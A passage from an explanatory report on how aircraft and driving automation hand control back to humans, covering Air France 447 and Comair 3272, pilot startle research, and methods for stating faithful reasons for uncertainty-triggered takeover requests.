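| 2:10:10 | 5 s | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 2:10:16 | 11 s | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | 31 s | The left speed display recovers and shows 223 knots |
| 2:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds |
| 2:11:42 | 97 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
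| 2:14:28 | 263 s | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot flying said "I have the controls" almost at once and made a deliberate input within seconds, which is an excellent takeover by the measure researchers use for drivers. But the input was wrong. It raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed.

BEA suggests several reasons for that first pull on the stick. The pilot was startled, had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, and may have been reacting to the false reading of a 300-foot loss of altitude. It is harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling. The pilot may have been busy controlling the aircraft's roll, which had become more sensitive to the stick.

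A change in the *control law*, the rules the computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, made the pull more dangerous. Under the A330's normal law, the aircraft will not stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. When the flight control computers rejected the airspeed readings, they switched to an alternate law without that protection. The monitoring pilot read out the change, but neither pilot discussed what it meant.

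The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and stalled. It fell for about three minutes with its nose up, and nobody on board survived. None of the three pilots mentioned a stall at any point.

### The reason the crew did not get

The crew needed to know that the speed readings were unreliable, but no message mentioned the procedure for this situation. The procedure includes switching off the flight director and holding a known pitch and thrust instead of trying to hold a speed.

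The change of control law was triggered by a check for a sudden drop in speed, which is designed specifically to detect blockage of several Pitot probes. BEA associates this check with a message labelled "PROBE PITOT 1+2 / 2+3 / 1+3", which names the probes in pairs, but nothing of the kind appeared on the pilots' displays. BEA concludes that several systems had identified the origin of the problem, but that each system's messages described only how that system was affected.

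In this case a faithful reason would have been easy to give, because the engineers who wrote the check knew what it was for and could also have written the message. "Speeds unreliable" would have reported exactly what the computers had found. "Pitot probes iced" would have been an inference about the cause, since insects or tape can also corrupt the readings, but it would probably have been right.

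The messages that did appear made the diagnosis harder. They moved around the screen as higher-priority messages arrived. One gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which could lead a crew to worry about flying too fast. The copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator some months earlier, but in that session the speeds disagreed and no messages appeared. The real event therefore looked like a different and much bigger failure.

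The monitoring pilot then tried to fix the problem by switching the right-hand display to another source of speed data. The original source was about to recover, so the switch left a false speed on the flying pilot's display for longer. A message listing the faulty sources might have prevented this.

### Whether the reason would have saved the flight

The evidence is mixed on whether one line of text would have prevented the accident. The monitoring pilot announced the loss of the speeds after 11 seconds, without a message reporting it, and the other pilot agreed. They still did not connect the loss with the procedure. BEA cautions that the pilots' words may not reflect a full understanding.

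The 13 earlier events support the same conclusion. Four of the crews did not recognise that their airspeed readings were unreliable, and BEA found no sign that any of the 13 applied the procedure for it. All 13 still landed safely. They kept a normal cruise attitude or descended on purpose and, apart from those descents, stayed within about a thousand feet of their altitude. The longest continuous loss of speed data lasted three minutes and 20 seconds and ended by itself.

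A simulation of Air France 447 gave a similar result. Without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The crew could have survived without knowing the cause if they had kept the wings level and done little else. An instruction such as "hold pitch" might have helped them more than any reason, just as naming an outcome or an action helped more than naming a cause in the driving experiments.

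A clear reason for the handover could still have helped indirectly, by making the later signals easier to judge. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and came back several times, which made them look trustworthy whenever they were visible. When they returned, their target had changed from the cruising altitude to a climb, first at 6,000 feet a minute and later at 1,400. A pilot who followed them would have kept the nose up during the stall warning. This is why the procedure for unreliable airspeed has pilots switch the crossbars off.

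The stall warning itself became misleading. The aircraft treats its angle measurements as invalid when all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, which silences the warning. This happened deep in the stall. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was correct, the measurements became valid and the warning returned. At least twice the pilot responded by pulling up again, which stopped the warning, so the system unintentionally rewarded the wrong action.

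### What the investigators recommended

BEA made 41 recommendations, many of them about training, search and rescue, or flight recorders. Those on displays asked EASA to:

- study a dedicated warning for the crew when monitoring of this kind triggers;
- review whether the flight director should return without a pilot switching it on;
- make the flight director disappear, or give suitable guidance, during a stall warning;
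- determine when a stall warning must include a dedicated visual signal;
- review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

BEA also asked EASA and the FAA to consider a display of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air. This angle determines whether the wings stall, and the pilots could not see it.

The commission that investigated the Birgenair crash had already recommended the first of these ideas, a specific warning for unreliable airspeed, more than a decade before Air France 447.

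Like the recorders in level 3 cars, the flight recorder lacked some of the data investigators needed. It stored about 1,300 parameters, but not the position of the crossbars or the speed on the right-hand display, where the pilot flying was looking. BEA could only partly reconstruct these from other data, so it repeated an old recommendation for a camera that records the whole instrument panel.

### An autopilot that hid the problem until it let go

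The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected almost as soon as the readings went wrong, but on Comair flight 3272 it stayed engaged for too long. The Comair aircraft, a twin-propeller Embraer EMB-120, crashed near Monroe, Michigan, on 9 January 1997 as it approached Detroit. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) is the official report on the accident.

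Ice was building up on the wings. The pilots did not switch on the de-icing boots on the wings' leading edges, probably because they had not noticed significant ice, according to the investigators' conclusions in the FAA's *Comair Findings*. This was consistent with the airline's procedures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Crash Investigation Calls for Change in Anti-Icing Procedures*, Comair told its pilots to wait until they saw half an inch of ice because of a belief that using the boots too early could do harm.

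The aircraft was turning left. The autopilot turned the control wheel right to hold the bank at 20 degrees, but the bank kept growing. As it passed 45 degrees, the stall warning started and the autopilot disconnected. With nothing holding it to the right, the wheel swung left. The bank rapidly increased to 140 degrees, more than halfway to upside down, and the nose dropped to 50 degrees below the horizon, according to the FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*. The investigators named the autopilot's disengagement among the factors in the roll.

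Bainbridge warned about this kind of hidden fault. The pilots took over an aircraft that was already out of control, and their takeover made things worse.

The system could have alerted the crew earlier, without mentioning ice, because the gap between the aircraft's actual bank angle and the angle the autopilot commanded was growing. If it had warned them when the bank exceeded the commanded angle by five degrees, the alert would have come at 25 degrees of bank instead of 45, while the autopilot was still holding the wheel. A message such as "Bank increasing, wheel held right" would have been faithful because it reports only the autopilot's action and the result. The pilots would still have had to work out the cause, but they would have known that something was wrong with the aircraft and roughly how much the autopilot's control input was masking it.

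Regulators adopted much of this idea. The FAA's policy notice *ANM-99-01* records investigators' concerns that autopilots could perform manoeuvres pilots would not expect, and that flight manuals were too vague about autopilots' limits. *SE032*, a set of recommendations on autopilot design, advises telling the crew if the aircraft's response differs significantly from what the autopilot has commanded. It also warns against autopilots that disconnect while properly correcting a deviation.

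The FAA guidance now covers the masking of a potential hazard as a separate topic. Its "bark before bite" section covers alerts that come before an abrupt disconnection. These alerts give pilots time to prepare, as takeover requests do for drivers.

### Startle and surprise

The BEA considered the copilots' surprise normal for any crew and thought it contributed to the first violent inputs. Startle and surprise can briefly impair a pilot's performance and have contributed to several fatal losses of control, according to *Recovery from startle and surprise*.

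In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) put 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator that could reproduce flight beyond the stall. The pilots first practised with predictable stalls. Each then recovered from one stall they expected and one that surprised them. Because the same pilots flew in both conditions, differences in skill between groups cannot explain the result.

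*The effect of surprise on upset recovery performance*, the conference version, reports that the surprised pilots had significantly more difficulty following parts of the recommended recovery procedure. They had just practised the procedure, so lack of knowledge did not cause the difficulty. The result also casts doubt on training that announces each failure in advance, as the Air France copilots' stall training did. The copilots' exercises also took place at low altitude, where the margin before the stall warning is larger.

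Less predictable practice may help pilots handle surprises. In another experiment by Landman's group, described by PsyPost, 20 airline pilots learned manoeuvres in an unfamiliar aircraft. Those who trained less predictably later used throttle and airspeed better in a surprise situation. One of the researchers pointed out that the reliability of modern aircraft makes each failure more surprising, which suggests the problem will grow as automation improves.

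Recognising a problem and recovering from it are separate skills. Landman (2023) tested each in 40 commercial pilots, who flew an expected stall before training and an unexpected one afterwards, then took a test on recognising the signs of a stall. The distinction matters for Air France 447, whose crew never attempted a recovery. EASA has also tried a technique for managing startle with 40 KLM pilots, in a course that fit into an airline's normal recurrent training time.

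The 2017 experiment varied what the pilots expected but not what the aircraft displayed, so it cannot show whether a clearer message would have made surprise less harmful. It does suggest that any message should be simple enough for someone who is temporarily thinking badly to understand.

### More time, but a harder diagnosis

The crew of Air France 447 had 263 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the aircraft hitting the sea, about 26 times the ten seconds that a level 3 car gives its driver. But BEA thought that by about two minutes after the disconnection, only an exceptionally determined crew with a good grasp of the situation could perhaps have recovered. The 14-word explanation in the driving example took 5.6 seconds, so a crew could hear it about 20 times in two minutes, and the objection that a reason takes too long to deliver is weak in cruise.

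Height provides this time, so the advantage shrinks near the ground. It also shrinks when the automation has already used up the margin, as on the Comair flight.

The pilots had little attention to spare. In the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, another alarm, for leaving the selected altitude, sounded for 34 seconds. The monitoring pilot was reading messages aloud while trying to watch the flight path. BEA cites research in which people under a heavy workload miss sounds that conflict with what they see, which may be why nobody reacted to the stall warning. Another message would have helped only if it had replaced some of the others.

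The evidence was also ambiguous, because some of it could suggest either a stall or excessive speed. A stalling wing shakes the aircraft, but pilots learn to associate shaking with excessive speed too. The loud airflow could also suggest high speed. An arrow on the speed display indicated acceleration at about the time the stall warning began, probably because the reading jumped as a probe recovered. The pilot flying later said "I have the impression we have speed" and cut the thrust. In 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 with iced probes made a similar mistake, taking the stall warning for a sign of high speed.

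When a car gives a wrong reason for handing back control, or none, the driver can usually see a possible reason through the windscreen. The Air France pilots, in cloud at night, had only their instruments and their sense of motion, and both supported the wrong diagnosis.

### One pilot in the cockpit

Manufacturers and regulators have considered letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. The automation would then hand control back to one pilot, with the other some distance away and perhaps asleep.

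EASA commissioned a three-year study of the idea from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The results are meant to inform rulemaking, according to EASA's *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. The simulator part of the project, described in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), examined pilots' workload, situation awareness and decisions in normal flight and when something failed.

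The study concluded in June 2025 that safety equivalent to that of a normal crew "can currently not be demonstrated", as quoted in African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. This leaves open whether better technology could provide the missing proof. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking among the risks that today's cockpits could not adequately reduce.

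Air France 447 had two pilots at the controls and a third resting, so it gives some idea of what a lone pilot would lose. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told the other several times to descend, and for a while the nose came down. This cross-checking gave the flight its best chance. The monitoring pilot first called the captain 44 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the captain took another 53 seconds to return. By then the aircraft was in a deep stall, and the captain had not seen how it got there. A resting pilot would face the same problem as a driver who looks up from a film, but would have less to see.

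EASA had already moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). Meanwhile, it is working on requirements for "smart cockpit" technology that would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. A system that finds a pilot unfit would need to select who takes control, which is harder than checking whether the driver is available in a level 3 car.

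### Rules for learned systems

The A330's disconnection logic consists of written rules, so an engineer can say in advance what each rule detects. EASA is now preparing for aviation systems that learn from data. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). According to EASA, the proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets out detailed specifications meant to keep aviation at least as safe as it is now.

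Explainability is one of the main elements of EASA's approach to AI, alongside technical robustness, human oversight and the reduction of safety risks. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA wants to classify AI systems by how much authority they have, and to base the requirements on that level and the possible effect on safety. A learned autopilot that decides when to give up control would presumably rank high on both, well above a program that suggests a route.

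The framework is general and applies to every part of aviation. EASA planned a second proposal to connect it with existing aviation rules, and a requirement about autopilot warnings would probably belong there. Air France 447 suggests that if one of the aircraft's systems has identified why the automation is handing back control, and the reason would change what the pilots do, the requirement should be to show them that reason before the list of everything else that has stopped working.

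## Turning an uncertainty score into a stated reason

A learned policy triggers a takeover request when its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold, for example 0.5. The driver needs to know what caused the request, such as fog, but very different scenes can produce the same score. The system therefore needs a further computation to link the score to its cause in the scene.

An explanation of how the policy is driving can completely miss the source of the uncertainty. Suppose the steering command depends only on the bend ahead, while fog affects only how reliable the command is. An explanation of the command would mention the bend and leave out the fog. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) use a statistical version of this example in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* to argue that uncertainty needs its own explanations.

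Researchers have several ways to turn an uncertainty score into a stated reason, but they have tested most of them on image classifiers, tabular data or robot arms, and few in cars.

### Ambiguous or unfamiliar

As in the earlier example of five networks judging a bend, the simplest approach uses the networks' predictions to split the score into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The car could display "Road unclear" if the aleatoric part is larger and "Unfamiliar road layout" if the epistemic part is larger. Neither message identifies the cause, but the distinction is useful because a driver can probably help more with an unfamiliar layout.

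People seem to want different help when a case is ambiguous than when the system lacks knowledge. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) describes a survey on AI that prescribes drugs, which showed clinicians one unlabeled case of each kind. About 60% said the cases required fundamentally different reviews. For the ambiguous case, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15% wanted the system to abstain. When the system lacked knowledge, 37% wanted the options and 47% wanted it to abstain. A remote operator might have time to review a summary of options, but a driver does not.

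Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a similar distinction into a robot arm's requests. The robot generates several possible actions and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model then chooses the outcome that best fits the instruction, or "none of the above". As in KnowNo, conformal prediction produces a set of plausible answers. If several actions remain in the set, the robot asks which one the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movements. The type of request therefore gives part of the reason for it. In ambiguous situations, the method did 30% better than earlier ones that trusted the model's confidence without adjusting it.

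Splitting the score works less well if the two parts rise together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that, on a large collection of photographs, estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were much more strongly correlated than the true values. A car with this problem might score high on both in almost any difficult scene.

The right label also depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random only until someone knows the coin's exact physical state. Similarly, fog that hides a lorry causes irreducible uncertainty for a car with only cameras, but not for one that also has radar.

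### Dividing the score among causes

Attribution methods start with the uncertainty score and a list of inputs, and give each input a share of the score. One way to calculate the shares is with *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Watson and colleagues replaced the payoff with uncertainty. The share of cause j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ u(S and j) − u(S) ]

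Here d is the number of possible causes, and the sum covers every group S of causes that leaves out j, including the empty group. The term u(S) is the policy's uncertainty when only the causes in S are present. The first bracket is a weight that makes every order of adding the causes count equally, and the second is the rise in uncertainty from adding j to S.

Suppose a car meets fog on a road with faded lane lines. The table gives invented uncertainty scores for two policies.

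| | Neither cause | Fog only | Faded lines only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Policy B | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

With two causes, each order has a weight of one half. For policy A:

fog = ½ (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45

faded lines = ½ (0.2 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35

The shares add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Fog alone adds 0.2 and faded lines alone add 0.1. The other 0.5 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them.

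With a threshold of 0.5, policy A would not request a takeover for either cause alone. If the car displays the cause with the largest share, "Fog", the driver will expect requests in fog on freshly painted roads, where this policy keeps driving. Policy B has the same shares, 0.45 and 0.35, but would request a takeover for fog alone, so the driver cannot tell from the shares which kind of policy the car uses. "Fog over faded lines" would be a better message for policy A, but to produce it the software has to report the effect of the combination separately.

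*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a simulation in which heavy rain and a partly blocked view together severely reduced a car's confidence in what it detected.

Shapley values also need a lot of computation. With 40 possible causes, there are more than 500 billion groups for each one, so software has to use a sample of them. It also has to define "no fog", usually by substituting values from other data, and this choice can change the shares. So can the choice of u. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) points out that each such function is used to answer a different question. Shares of the total uncertainty may differ from shares of its epistemic part.

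A driving policy poses a further problem because its inputs are pixels rather than named conditions such as fog. Attributing the uncertainty to pixels produces a map of the image regions that raise it. This can work when the cause is a strange object, but fog covers the whole image, so the map might highlight nearly everything.

Tests of attribution have had mixed results. Watson and colleagues added noise to one measurement in each of four data sets, and their method clearly identified the altered measurement. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) similarly tested a different technique, which explains the prediction many times with dropout and measures how much the explanations vary. They moved one of a wine's 11 measurements far outside its usual range and checked whether that measurement rose in the ranking of causes.

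It rose with three of the five explanation methods that Schiller and colleagues combined with this technique, but fell with two widely used ones, LIME and SHAP, the latter based on Shapley values. SHAP's rankings also had almost nothing in common between runs. The researchers had expected this because their technique assumes explanations without random sampling, so the result doesn't count directly against Watson's method. More worryingly, when they inverted the colours of small patches in images of handwritten digits, every method they tested ranked those patches lower as causes of uncertainty.

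Schiller and colleagues used eight measures of quality and concluded that no single one is enough. For example, SHAP scored best for stability under small changes to the wine data but did badly on most other measures.

### The smallest change that would restore confidence

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a similar scene in which the model would have been certain. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach for uncertainty. Its method, CLUE, looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the model certain while keeping the input realistic.

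Changing pixels directly would not work well, because tiny, meaningless changes can make a network confident. CLUE therefore uses a generative model, which turns a short code z into a realistic image. It starts with the code for the original image and adjusts it to minimise

uncertainty(image from z) + distance(image from z, original image)

The first term favours images that make the model certain, and the second favours images close to the original. After at most 35 adjustments, the method highlights the differences between the two images.

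In the fog example, policy A's uncertainty would fall to 0.2 without the fog and to 0.3 with fresh lane lines. Both are below the threshold, so "There would have been no request in clear weather" and "There would have been no request with fresh lines" are both true. CLUE would choose whichever gave the lower sum of uncertainty and distance, so its choice depends on how the developer measures distance. Clearing fog changes nearly every pixel, so CLUE might choose the fresh lines even if a driver would find fog the more natural explanation. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) identifies CLUE's main limits as having many possible answers and being slow to compute, and offers one variant that finds several answers and another that summarises them.

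Antorán and colleagues tested whether their explanations helped people predict when a model would be uncertain, which drivers also need to learn to do with their cars. Participants saw one case where the model was uncertain and one where it was certain, then predicted whether it would be certain about a new case. The cases were law-school and criminal records, and ten machine-learning students took each version of the test.

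| How the researchers chose the certain case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| Another person's choice | 62% |
| At random | 62% |
| One step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest | 53% |

The last method did worse than a random case, so a poor explanation can be worse than an arbitrary one. CLUE also depends on a good generative model. With a weak one, the new image differs from the original in ways unrelated to the uncertainty. For a car, a kerb might disappear along with the fog, and the explanation would wrongly include the kerb.

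Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, applied similar methods to a classifier that recognises seven German speed-limit signs. They lowered its confidence by showing it an unfamiliar sign or by changing an image's brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation. Their method closest to CLUE found a confident counterfactual for every image but took 4.3 seconds per image. At 120 km/h, a car covers 142 metres in that time, and the average driver would already have taken over. Reconstructing the image with a network trained on normal signs took 0.014 seconds but produced a confident counterfactual for only 75% of the images.

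### Showing similar training examples

Software can also retrieve real images instead of generating a new one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses the network's internal representations, as some novelty scores do, but shows a person the nearest training examples from the predicted class and from every other class. If none of them looks like the current scene, the person can see that the network has no good precedent for it.

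This avoids the invented details of a generative model, and the search can be fast. But the person has to work out what differs, which is much too slow for a driver with ten seconds. The method better suits an investigator, or perhaps a remote operator whose car has stopped. Images that are close in the network's representation may also look unrelated to a person. For example, an image of a foggy road might be close to one taken through a dirty lens because fog and dirt both lower the contrast.

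### Choosing from a list of causes

A classifier can sort handovers into named causes, such as "fog", "roadworks" and "sensor fault". It takes in sensor data or conditions such as the weather, and learns from past cases that people have labelled. Its output is already a short phrase, so this method is the easiest to fit into a takeover request.

The approach builds on research into test-drive reports. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) used language-processing software to extract the causes of disengagements from these reports. The software found both broad categories and specific causes, such as a module that generated a wrong path and froze. However, test drivers had started more than 80% of the disengagements, often as a precaution, so many of these causes explain a driver's decision to take control rather than a system's decision to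 hand it back.

Fixed lists are also incomplete. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) started with an existing list of categories for its interviews with Tesla users, including perception, planning, control, hardware and software, but had to add subcategories for answers that did not fit. A classifier without the right category will choose a wrong one. In the fog example, it would have to choose between "fog" and "faded lines" unless the developer had included a category for the combination.

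Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used software to find the categories. They ran an object detector on street images and recorded where it missed something. Their program then grouped the images by weather, type of road, time of day and image qualities such as brightness, and learned a readable rule for each group. The detector was unreliable in two of the ten groups. One of these consisted of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights.

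A rule like this could be stated as "Too dark to see reliably", but it rarely fires when it should. According to the published scores, the monitor flagged only about 4% of the images in which the detector missed an object. A monitor that guessed at random caught about half, though with far more false alarms. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to catch because they had already excluded the two unreliable groups. Their argument is not very convincing, since the detector still missed objects in about 40% of the remaining images. The rules describe the average effect of a condition and are of little use for judging a particular image.

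The labels limit every classifier of this kind. If the people who labelled past handovers wrote "roadworks" whenever they saw cones, the classifier will learn to give roadworks as the reason when cones are present, even when low sun triggered the handover.

### Sentences from a driving model

A vision-language-action model can describe causes in text it generates itself. In Nvidia's Alpamayo, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a language component receives camera images, the car's recent movement and a text prompt, and generates a "Chain-of-Causation", a short text that connects a driving decision with its causes. A second component uses the language component's internal state to turn random noise into the acceleration and curvature values that define the car's path.

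The second component can plan a path without relying on the text, because the internal state also contains information from the images. The text may therefore not be the reason for the path, even though it looks like the reason because it comes first. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that in some driving models, even a stated left or right turn does not reliably match the path.

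The training data determines what kind of reason the model learns to write. For *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia combined automatic labelling with human input to create the example texts, then trained the model further to make its reasoning consistent with its driving. These texts explain why the car brakes or changes lanes, not why the policy is uncertain. A developer who wanted the model to give reasons for handovers would need example texts that explain handovers. *Learning from Mistakes* came close to providing these with its simulated takeovers. Its original text labels came from the internal logic of the driving program that took over, and the researchers rewrote them because they could lack urgency or a clear cause.

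A separate model can also write the reason. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance*, trained a vision-language model to predict failures of commercial lane-keeping systems one to three seconds ahead and explain them. The model has no access to the systems' internals, so it uses the dashcam image, vehicle data and lane outlines from LaneNet, an open program. They avoided the best available lane detector because it would have overestimated what cars from 2019 to 2022 could detect.

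The model was right in 69.8% of 1,000 test cases, while always predicting "no failure" would have been right in 54.4%. It missed more than half of the failures. Its explanations scored high, at 71.7 out of 100, when the researchers measured how closely their wording matched explanations written by people. But "sharp curve to the right" would score nearly as well as "sharp curve to the left", and the human writers had also inferred the causes from outside the system.

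Pohland and Tomlin created the cause of the classifier's low confidence themselves, then checked whether their explanations named it. They described the classifier's training set to LLaMA 3.2, a general vision-language model, and asked why the classifier lacked confidence in an image.

| Speed-limit signs | Original image only | With a counterfactual image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 98% | 81% |
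| Noise | 10% | 64–74% |
| Brightness | 4% | 12–21% |
| Saturation | 0% | 11–14% |
| Contrast | 0% | 1–3% |
| Unfamiliar sign | 2% | 0–1% |
| Average | 19% | 29–31% |

The 19% average is hardly better than chance, since a model that always answered "pixelation" would get 17%. Adding a counterfactual helped because the model could compare two images. Fine-tuning on a few thousand images with correct explanations raised the average to nearly 100%, with or without counterfactuals. But this turned the model into a classifier for six known causes, and the test included no other causes. LLaMA 3.2 is small and old by current standards, so a newer model would probably do better without fine-tuning.

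### Why unfamiliarity is hard to put into words

The unfamiliar sign in this test was a 20 km/h limit, and the classifier had learned only limits from 30 to 120 km/h. The language model almost never identified the problem, even when given a description of the training set. This is probably because a 20 km/h sign looks like any other speed-limit sign, whereas noise is visible in an image.

If the system gives fog as the reason for a handover, the driver can look for it. The driver can also see an unusual pattern of cones, but not that the policy is uncertain because its training set lacked similar scenes. A driver who has passed many such layouts may find the message "Unfamiliar cones" puzzling even if it is true.

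Each method has trouble when the cause is something missing. Attribution can highlight the cones but can't show why they matter. CLUE replaces an unfamiliar input with the nearest familiar one, and Pohland and Tomlin's counterfactuals similarly changed the 2 on the sign to a digit the classifier knew. The explanation, "The model would be certain if the sign said 30", is correct, but the reader has to work out that the model never learned about 20. A list of causes can include "unfamiliar", but that label covers everything the developer didn't anticipate.

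The network's concepts are also less reliable in these cases. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into concepts and labels them. The active concepts matched an image's content less often when the image was unfamiliar, especially in the later layers, which represent more abstract features. A message built from such concepts would be most likely to name the wrong thing when the scene is new, for example by calling a strange row of cones a fence.

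Unfamiliarity can also come from a combination of ordinary things. Policy A might have been trained on thousands of foggy roads and thousands with faded lines, but hardly any with both. Its high score would then be largely epistemic. "Fog over faded lines" would describe the scene correctly but leave out the lack of training data. The same score could also arise because no camera can find faded lines in fog, however much training data the policy has.

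Developers can separate these possibilities by changing the training set instead of the image. If they add foggy roads with faded lines and the uncertainty falls, missing data was at least part of the cause. Schiller and colleagues describe similar earlier work, in which Bley and colleagues identified features that were rare in the training data and reduced the uncertainty by retraining on a fuller set. Retraining can help an investigator or improve the next software version, but it can take days, so it cannot supply the message for a driver.

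The most practical message for the driver probably combines a location with a statement that the scene is unfamiliar, such as "Unusual layout at the cones". The software could get the location from attribution and infer unfamiliarity from a high epistemic uncertainty score or a large distance to the nearest training examples. The message is vague about the cause, but the driver learns where to look.

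## Whether a learned policy's stated reasons are faithful

A driver may find a message such as "Unusual layout at the cones" convincing even if something else triggered the takeover request. To find the actual trigger, a researcher has to alter the scene or the policy and see how the uncertainty score changes. In studies of driving explanations, researchers more often compare the text with reasons people wrote, or ask people whether it is correct.

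### What counts as evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should not be used to test whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Reasons written by people are also unsuitable for the test, because they describe what the model should have based its decision on. When the model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation has to report whatever led to it.

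Better user performance is not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with these highlights because they learn to trust answers that come with highlighted words, yet none of the highlights reflects how the system reached its answer. A takeover message could also help without being faithful. If a car displayed "Roadworks ahead" at every row of cones, drivers would look at the cones and steer around them, whatever had triggered the request.

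Judging explanations by people's approval may even favour the wrong kind. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), people were more satisfied with explanations that gave an automated car's purpose than with counterfactual ones. A test of faithfulness produces counterfactual explanations, such as "There would have been no request without the fog".

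Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, distinguished *introspective explanations*, which draw on the controller's internal state, from *rationalisations*, which justify its behaviour afterwards. Their controller was a network with an attention map, a set of weights showing how much each part of the image contributes to its calculation. They built two introspective text generators, one that used the controller's map directly and one that learned to attend to similar regions. A third generator, which produced rationalisations, attended to regions independently of the controller's map. In one clip the controller attended to the vehicle in front. The introspective generators gave that slow vehicle as the reason for the car's behaviour, while the rationalising generator produced "because it's turning to the right".

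Judges then rated explanations for 250 video clips, accepting 66.0% from the generator that learned to attend to regions similar to the controller's, 64.0% of the rationalisations and 62.4% from the generator that used the controller's own map. With 250 clips, chance could easily move each figure by three points, so the ratings do not show a reliable difference between the two kinds of explanation. All three versions had learned from texts by people who watched the videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors. Calling an explanation introspective also does not guarantee that it is faithful, because the researchers note that a region can receive attention without affecting the controls.

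### Removing the fog and adding it

Suppose a car requests a takeover whenever its uncertainty score exceeds 0.5, and has just done so with the message "Fog". An investigator can edit the fog out of the recorded images and rerun the policy on them. If the score falls below 0.5, the car would not have made the request without the fog. The investigator can also add fog to a clear scene. If the score rises above 0.5, fog is enough to trigger a request in that scene.

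The table shows the four possible outcomes for a foggy road with faded lane lines. Policies A and B are the invented ones from the Shapley example, and C and D are new.

| Policy | Fog removed | Fog added to a clear road with fresh lines | What this means for the message "Fog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.45, no request | 0.55, request | Well supported: the request needed the fog, and fog can trigger one alone |
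| A | 0.2, no request | 0.3, no request | Incomplete: the request needed the fog, but also something else |
| C | 0.7, request | 0.6, request | Incomplete: fog can trigger a request, but the car would have made this one anyway |
| D | 0.8, request | 0.2, no request | Probably false: the fog seems to have made no difference to the request |

A driver who learns from the message will be misled in a different way under each of the last three policies. With policy A, the driver will expect the car to hand over in fog that it can handle. With policy C, the driver may relax on a clear road with faded lines, where the car will hand over. With policy D, the driver will make both mistakes.

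### What spoils the fog test

When causes interact, the result depends on which clear scene the investigator picks. Adding fog raises policy A's score to only 0.3 on a road with fresh lines, but to 0.9 on one with faded lines. Both roads are clear before the fog is added, so testing just one scene can lead to either conclusion, depending on the road.

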